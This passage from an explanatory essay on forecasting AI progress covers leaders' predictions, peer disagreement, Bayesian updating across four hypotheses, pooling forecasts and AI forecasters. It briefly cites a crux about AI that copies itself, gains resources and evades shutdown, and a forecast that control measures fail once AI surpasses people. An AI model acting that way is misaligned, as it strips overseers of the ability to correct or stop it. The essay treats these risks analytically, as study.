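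The calculation is a useful warning that a doubled pace for the company implies a much larger change for its researchers, but it is a weak check on the figure of 12. If algorithms supplied half of the old growth, METR's low figure of 1.3 implies that they now improve 1.6 times as fast, which takes 2.6 times as much labour. Its high figure of 3 implies that they improve 5 times as fast, which takes 25 times as much labour. Almost any poll result would have fallen in that range. Cotra herself says that substantially more or less than 10 is plausible, and she hadn't seen the deleted evidence.

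### Predictions by company leaders

Few predictions by the leaders of AI companies are precise enough to grade, and those that are have mixed results. Their records therefore give little reason to think that being close to the work makes people better forecasters.

In August 2023, Dario Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that within two or three years an AI could seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. His prediction was largely right, and many academics would have disagreed with it at the time. But he said "could", which makes the prediction hard to prove wrong.

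In March 2025 Amodei made a bolder forecast, that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and possibly almost all of it within a year. This was clearly wrong for the software industry as a whole. In October 2025 he said the forecast had come true within Anthropic and at several companies Anthropic worked with. Greenblatt looked into the claim that month and doubted that it held even for Anthropic as a whole. Amodei was right that AI would soon write a great deal of code, but his dates were too early, and he seems to have generalised from the teams around him to everyone else.

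In April 2024 Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, predicted an AI smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025, or within two years at most. Both dates passed without such an AI. In 2020 he had expected AI to be vastly smarter than people in less than five years.

Four predictions by two people can't establish a success rate, and people remember the bold ones. The four predictions do fit the pattern in the older records, where forecasters were better at predicting what a technology could do than when everyone would be using it. Company leaders also speak to investors, recruits and governments at once, so the dates they give in public may differ from the ones they plan by, and their spending is probably a better guide to what they believe.

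### When should a reader defer?

Philosophers and economists have asked what people should do when they disagree with someone who seems equally rational. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the economist Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior must assign the same probability to an event if each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

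People can agree without showing each other their evidence, so redaction alone doesn't prevent agreement. Suppose a reader and METR both start with a 20% chance that AI is doubling the pace of research, or odds of 1 to 4. METR then studies secret data and announces 50%, or even odds. The reader can infer that the data had a likelihood ratio of 4, and should also move to 50% without seeing the data.

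The theorem's conditions also fail for other reasons. It assumes that both sides calculate perfectly and report honestly. Outsiders rarely know where an insider started, and the previous section showed how far reasonable priors can differ. If METR had started at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, its announcement of 50% would imply a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and the reader should move from 20% to about 27%. An insider's prior is therefore worth asking about. An insider who started near 0% and now says 50% should move a listener much further than one who has always said 50%.

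Other philosophers dropped these idealised conditions. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. They have been right equally often, but this time one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and treat both answers as about equally likely. Adam Elga defends the same *equal weight view* in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He argues that before comparing answers, each friend would have said they were equally likely to be right if they disagreed, and that the disagreement gives neither a reason to change that judgment.

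Elga points out that the equal weight view is less demanding in messy disputes. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about so many related questions that neither considers the other equally reliable on the subject. Many AI sceptics and believers likewise disagree about benchmarks, economic history and each other's judgement, so the equal weight view doesn't require them to give each other's opinions as much weight as their own.

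Thomas Kelly objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that the view pays too little attention to the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance, but two people carelessly arrive at 70% and 90%. Averaging gives 80%, and it would be odd if two mistakes made 80% reasonable. Kelly thinks another person's opinion is evidence, but the original evidence still counts, so someone who has read it correctly may move less than halfway toward the other person's estimate.

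His reply is useful only to a reader who can examine the evidence. Anyone can look at the points on METR's chart, compare the ways of fitting them and decide that 1.9 is too high. But the reader has no evidence to examine for AI's 80% share, and can only ask how reliable METR has been and how its estimate compares with those of other people who saw the data. METR knows much more than the reader about that share, so it is more than a peer on that question, but it has no such advantage on whether AI will transform the economy by 2036.

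### Reading a claim from inside a company

Sources that share data should count for less than their number suggests. If *n* forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two errors is *c*, their average is as precise as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*)

independent forecasts. Five forecasters who all start from METR's report might have a correlation of 0.8, which makes them worth 5/4.2, or about 1.2 forecasters. A sixth who uses the same report adds almost nothing. One who uses data from another company adds much more, which is why OpenAI's smaller acceleration matters even though its data have problems too.

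Statements against interest deserve more weight because people seldom make false ones. Suppose a company that wants to sell shares would claim rapid progress 90% of the time if progress were rapid and 60% if it were not. The claim then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If making the claim would instead force the company to pay for much stricter security, it might do so 70% of the time if progress were rapid and 10% if it were not, for a ratio of 7.

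A statement can help a company in one way and hurt it in another. Anthropic's admission that it was near its threshold brought obligations closer, but it also gave investors reason to think that the technology was improving quickly. Companies that sell shares also have a legal reason to list every possible risk. The admission is therefore stronger evidence than a claim that only helped the company, but weaker than one that only hurt it. The August report is easier to interpret because it leaned towards the answer that saved the company money, so readers should have suspected that the true figure was higher.

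Readers should also separate what an insider saw from what the insider inferred. The table does this for the claims around METR's report.

| Claim | Where it comes from | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up | Internal data that METR saw | Only people with access |
| Index scores rose 1.9 times as fast | Scores that METR saw, plus a choice of fit | Anyone can test the fit on the published points |
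| About 80% of the speed-up is due to AI | METR's judgement, mostly from deleted evidence | Only people with access, and they are unsure |
| Researchers' labour has to count about tenfold | Cotra's inference from the public report | Anyone |
| Superintelligence could arrive within a year | Cotra's extrapolation if the acceleration compounds | Anyone can question the assumptions |

The claim about training compute deserves the most trust, because METR saw the data, expressed confidence and had no obvious reason to distort the answer. The 80% figure deserves some trust, though a reader could reasonably keep a range of perhaps 40% to 90%. Cotra's job at METR gives her extrapolation no special authority, because she based it on the same public pages everyone else can read. Its reliability depends on its assumptions about how AI's help will grow.

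## Updating on evidence and combining forecasts

A reader who has chosen a prior and decided how far to trust METR's audit of Anthropic can combine the two using Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, as in the example of the wet umbrellas. With four hypotheses, it is easier to multiply each prior by the chance of the evidence under that hypothesis and rescale the results so they add up to 100%.

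The following numbers are invented for illustration. They give the chance of three findings under each hypothesis.

| Finding | Plateau | Slow effects | Fast effects | Runaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown in index growth | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| An audit finds doubled progress | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Slow gains in real work | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| All three, multiplied | 0.007 | 0.112 | 0.06 | 0.144 |

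A sceptic and an enthusiast accept all of these numbers but start from different priors.

| | Plateau | Slow effects | Fast effects | Runaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sceptic's prior* | 40% | 40% | 15% | 5% |
| After the index | 14% | 57% | 21% | 7% |
| After the audit | 3% | 52% | 25% | 20% |
| After the work data | 4% | 70% | 14% | 11% |
| *Enthusiast's prior* | 5% | 20% | 35% | 40% |
| After the index | 1% | 21% | 36% | 42% |
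| After the audit | 0.2% | 11% | 24% | 65% |
| After the work data | 0.3% | 22% | 21% | 57% |

The probability of a plateau falls to almost zero for both readers. The probability of a runaway rises, drawing from the plateau for the sceptic and mostly from fast effects for the enthusiast. The audit triples the odds of a runaway relative to slow effects, but the work data then reverse more than half of that increase. Together, the three findings multiply those odds by only 1.3.

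The two readers began 35 percentage points apart on the probability of a runaway and end 46 points apart, though neither has made a mistake. The enthusiast's odds of a runaway against slow effects are still 16 times the sceptic's, because both interpret the evidence the same way and so multiply their odds by the same factor. To reach even odds of a runaway, the sceptic would need further evidence about eight times as probable under a runaway as under the other hypotheses.

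Multiplying the probabilities of the findings also assumes that the findings are independent under each hypothesis. METR's audit relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, so the first two findings overlap. If capability has levelled off but the index keeps rising because companies train for its benchmarks, an audit that uses similar benchmarks could easily be wrong too. Raising the probability of the audit's finding under a plateau from 0.05 to 0.2 raises the sceptic's probability of a plateau from 4% to 16%.

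### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the sceptic reads about the audit in one newspaper and then in another. The second newspaper would have covered the audit whichever hypothesis is true, so its article has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the sceptic's probabilities. If the sceptic multiplies by the audit's likelihoods again, the chance of a runaway rises from 11% to 28%.

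Few people would count the same evidence twice on purpose, but it is easier to do by mistake when the sources look new. For example, Kokotajlo, Cotra and the AI Futures Project each reacted separately to the same METR report.

A second audit, by another team at another company, would add evidence, but less than the first did. Suppose that, once one audit has found a doubling, the second would also find one 80% of the time under a runaway and 50% of the time under the other hypotheses. The 50% reflects the chance that whatever misled the first team would also mislead the second. If the second audit does find a doubling, the sceptic should move from 11% to 17%.

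### Getting the likelihoods wrong

Under any one hypothesis, the probabilities of all possible results must add up to 100%, and a hypothesis that fits every result equally well gains no support from any of them. People forget this when they explain results afterwards. Someone who expects runaway AI progress may say they expected slow gains in real work because AI companies use their best systems for research first. If they would have said the same of fast gains, and give each a 90% chance, their probabilities add up to 180%. Someone who expects slow effects can make the same mistake by treating weak productivity figures as confirmation and strong ones as a passing boom.

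Setting likelihoods after seeing the result is harder to avoid. The table gives a doubled pace a 20% chance under slow effects. Someone who already knows the result could argue for 10%, or for 40% because reasoning training alone might have doubled the pace. The sceptic would end up with a 17% chance of a runaway using the 10% figure and a 7% chance using the 40% figure. Nobody can estimate such a number to within a factor of two, so the final figure is uncertain by at least that much. Writing the likelihoods down beforehand stops people from choosing them to suit the conclusion, though it doesn't make them accurate.

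Both priors in the example also add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for hypotheses that neither reader listed. Suppose each reader sets aside 10% for a single step up to a faster, steady pace, and shrinks the other four hypotheses in proportion. If the three findings have probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 under this new hypothesis, its probability rises to 29% for the sceptic and 21% for the enthusiast. The enthusiast's final probability for a runaway is then 45% instead of 57%. Nobody can assign likelihoods to futures they haven't thought of, so the best way to allow for them is to make every final probability a little less extreme.

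### Revisions one can see coming

Before the audit, the sceptic gives a runaway a 7.1% chance and gives a 22% chance that METR will find a doubling. A doubling would raise the 7.1% to 19.7%, and any other result would lower it to 3.7%. Weighted by the chance of each result, the two updated figures average 7.1%, the sceptic's current forecast. This always holds when probabilities are consistent. Someone who says "I'm at 7% now, but I expect to be at 20% by next summer" should already be close to 20%.

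The rule concerns the average change, not the most likely one. The sceptic will probably become less worried, with a small chance of becoming much more worried. The rule applies to an event's probability, not its median date. If AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, the median moves a year later with each year that passes without it, so a forecaster who keeps postponing the date may be consistent.

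The rule also limits how much a very confident person can expect to change their mind. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues point out in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think it more than 10% likely that they will later raise that figure above 1%.

### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts failed to persuade one another about the risk from AI. In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

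Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of the concerned group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

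The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave the political response to AI as the reason.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments well. The participants then looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. For some of these cruxes, the table gives each group's median probability that the event happens and, after the arrow, its median probability of catastrophe if it does.

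| Event by 2030 | Sceptics (start: 0.1%) | Concerned (start: 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% → 1% | 25% → 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 5% → 1% | 30% → 28% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their own estimates | 3% → 0.1% | 20% → 6% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution for making AI pursue human aims | 5% → 0.1% | 5% → 2% |
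| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% → 0.2% | 11.5% → 40% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 10% → 0.1% | 25% → 25% |

The first question was the best for bringing the groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues expected its answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Much of the expected effect comes from a "no" answer, since several more years of progress without such abilities would reassure the concerned group.

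For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Giving weight to their views could be sensible, because trusted colleagues who changed their minds would presumably have seen new evidence. It could also be group loyalty, and the study can't distinguish the two.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* suggests that no single question could be expected to close a large gap, since people who had such a question would already disagree less. This doesn't hold when two people agree completely on what an event would mean and differ only on whether it will happen, because finding out whether it happens then resolves their disagreement. But the participants mostly disagreed about what events would mean. This was again a dispute over reference classes, since the sceptics started from the assumption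 that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how most people would respond. Opponents also fail to persuade each other on subjects other than AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that only about a third of scholars in such projects reported that beliefs had changed, while about 41% called the matter complicated.

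The four hypotheses should be easier to test than a forecast of extinction by 2100, because they make different predictions about the next few years. But progress in many AI capabilities and economic growth both turned out to be weak cruxes in disagreements about catastrophe. Two people could therefore agree that AI is improving at a runaway pace and still disagree about the danger almost as much as before.

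### What rival authors agreed on

Some members of the teams behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* met at a workshop in July 2025 and spent two days looking for short-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, but found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought the two teams together to write a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published that November.

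Both sides use "strong AGI" for AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply. They agree that until it exists, AI will behave like a normal technology, because whenever AI takes over one task, people move to another and some other step becomes the bottleneck. They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful, so their hypothesis has a clear test.

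Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team agreed that a single AI system could beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They also agreed that they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They disagreed about what the benchmark scores would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, while the *AI 2027* team sees some of the benchmarks as important evidence that AI will soon automate AI research.

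If both camps expect AI to master the benchmarks, seeing it do so has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two views. It is evidence against a plateau, but it gives people who expect slow effects no reason to change their minds.

A prediction that rivals share can still be too cautious, and parts of this agreement have held up poorly. Both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely" and has since moved its dates earlier. Both also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. But according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), AI was solving important open problems in mathematics by mid-2026, though it is debatable whether it does so independently.

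### Averaging forecasts that disagree

Someone who doesn't want to pick a side can pool the forecasts. Suppose three people give a runaway 1%, 10% and 60%. The ordinary average is 24%. The median is 10%. A third method converts the probabilities to odds, multiplies them and takes the cube root:

(1/99 × 1/9 × 3/2)^(1/3) = 0.119

Odds of 0.119 to 1 are a probability of about 11%. This is the *geometric mean of odds*.

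The ordinary average makes sense if one of the three forecasters has the right model of AI and nobody knows which. A one-in-three chance that 60% is the right figure adds 20 points to the average, however sure the other two forecasters are. This makes the ordinary average suitable for cautious planning and for disputes between worldviews.

The geometric mean makes more sense if all three people have roughly sound judgement and each has made errors that could go either way. It also fits better with Bayes' rule. Suppose new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4. The geometric mean gives 32% whether the three people update before or after someone pools their forecasts. The ordinary average gives 40% if they update before pooling and 55% if they update after.

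Its weakness is that one extreme forecast can dominate it. If the lowest forecaster says 0.001% instead of 1%, the pooled figure falls from 11% to about 1%, and a single forecast of zero makes it zero. The ordinary average barely changes. People who give tiny probabilities seldom have a record of forecasts on similar questions that would justify them, so it is reasonable to use the median or drop the extremes.

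None of these methods accounts for forecasters having separate evidence. Suppose two people start at 20%, see different data with a likelihood ratio of 4 each, and both arrive at 50%. Every average of their forecasts is 50%. If their data are independent, however, both ratios should be applied to the starting odds, which gives 80%. If they had read the same report, 50% would be right. It is therefore worth checking what evidence each forecast was based on before pooling them.

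Adding forecasters doesn't always improve a combined forecast. In a tournament in early 2026, Metaculus (2026) pooled the forecasts of AI bots and compared them with those of its professional forecasters. Pools of two to ten of the best bots did somewhat better than the best bot alone, although the difference could have been due to chance. Pools of 30 or more did clearly worse, because the additional bots were weaker.

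### Can AI do the forecasting?

An AI forecaster is usually a language model with added software that makes it search for news, estimate how often similar events have happened and combine several forecasts. In September 2026 an AI forecaster won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on current events, for the first time. Others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. While the contest was under way, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning it at 15%.

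A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. The early 2026 tournament is a better test. On 99 questions, the team of leading bots scored 1.25 points below a team of ten professionals, with a 95% interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had been 20 points behind. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI and superforecasters about equally accurate on its set of questions.

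These results are more convincing than earlier claims that AI had matched human forecasters, because they come from live contests, where nobody knows the answer yet. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) explains that most of the earlier claims relied on questions whose answers were already known, so the AI may have seen them in its training data or in a misdated news article. The live results suggest that by late 2026 the best AI forecasters were about as good as the best people at questions that would be answered within a few months.

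Many forecasts about the four hypotheses are conditional, such as how likely a catastrophe is *if* governments require safety tests. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI in about 2025, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Policymakers usually want to know the effect of the tests themselves, which is harder still to forecast. Governments might require tests only after something had gone badly wrong, and then catastrophe would be more likely in the worlds with tests even if every test reduced the risk. The institute now studies this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

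Good forecasters, both human and AI, have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. These misses may all reflect a single error, but another possible explanation is that the usual method of starting from past frequencies and adjusting slightly works badly in this field. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters favour the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time". That is excellent advice for a question about the next three months, but using it to forecast whether growth will run away means assuming much of the answer.

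Telling the AI to assume the opposite doesn't solve the problem. Researchers at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI asked to forecast like a believer in rapid progress gives higher numbers for everything to do with AI, without working out what rapid progress would imply.

Nobody has yet tested AI forecasters over ten years. There may also be a limit to how predictable the world is. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for cinema takings. The study is weak evidence for a general limit, because both subjects are unusually hard to predict and sports leagues deliberately keep matches even. The post gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters.

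For now, AI forecasters are most useful for parts of the problem, such as how far the Epoch index will rise by June or whether a hospital regulator will approve a certain system. A reader can then use the answers in a calculation like the one above. AI forecasters read the same METR reports as everyone else, so their opinion on a runaway isn't independent of the human forecasts and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

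### Acting without choosing a hypothesis

A decision depends on all the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a government is considering two programmes. One costs $1 billion and pays for independent auditors and reporting rules for AI companies. The other costs $10 billion and prepares for an emergency in which AI improves faster than institutions can respond. The benefits in the table are invented and are in billions of dollars. The last two columns use the sceptic's and the enthusiast's final probabilities.

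| Programme | Plateau | Slow effects | Fast effects | Runaway | Expected, sceptic | Expected, enthusiast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors and reporting | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Emergency preparation | 0 | 0 | 5 | 40 | 5.2 | 23.8 |

Both readers should support the first programme, although the sceptic thinks a runaway unlikely and the enthusiast thinks it more likely than not. Their disagreement affects only the decision on the second programme, which is worth its $10 billion cost only on the enthusiast's estimate. If the sceptic had read a second newspaper article about the audit and counted it as new evidence, the sceptic would have put the second programme's expected benefit at $11.7 billion and supported it by mistake.

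The joint statement in Asterisk lists measures that its authors consider sensible in any of the futures they foresee. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and enough expertise inside governments to follow what AI companies are doing. They think AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They also want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect but agree would be dangerous.

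The agreement ends with measures that are burdensome, or that help under one hypothesis and do harm under another. Narayanan and Kapoor think that other ways of controlling AI can provide much of the protection needed if its aims aren't fully reliable. *AI 2027* predicts that those controls will fail once AI is far more capable than people. Slowing development would be very valuable if *AI 2027* is right, but would delay useful products for little gain if progress is about to level off. The choice therefore depends on how likely each hypothesis is and how much harm waiting could do. A government can start with a small step, such as drafting emergency rules without applying them, and postpone the larger decision until it has better evidence, provided that the evidence arrives in time.

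Disagreement is riskier when each party can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* analyses cases in which any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. Suppose five companies are each deciding whether to release a powerful new system that is in fact dangerous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one company releases it is 41%. The outcome depends on the most optimistic company, even if the average judgement is sound. A company that is alone in thinking a release safe should therefore treat the others' hesitation as evidence that it is mistaken.
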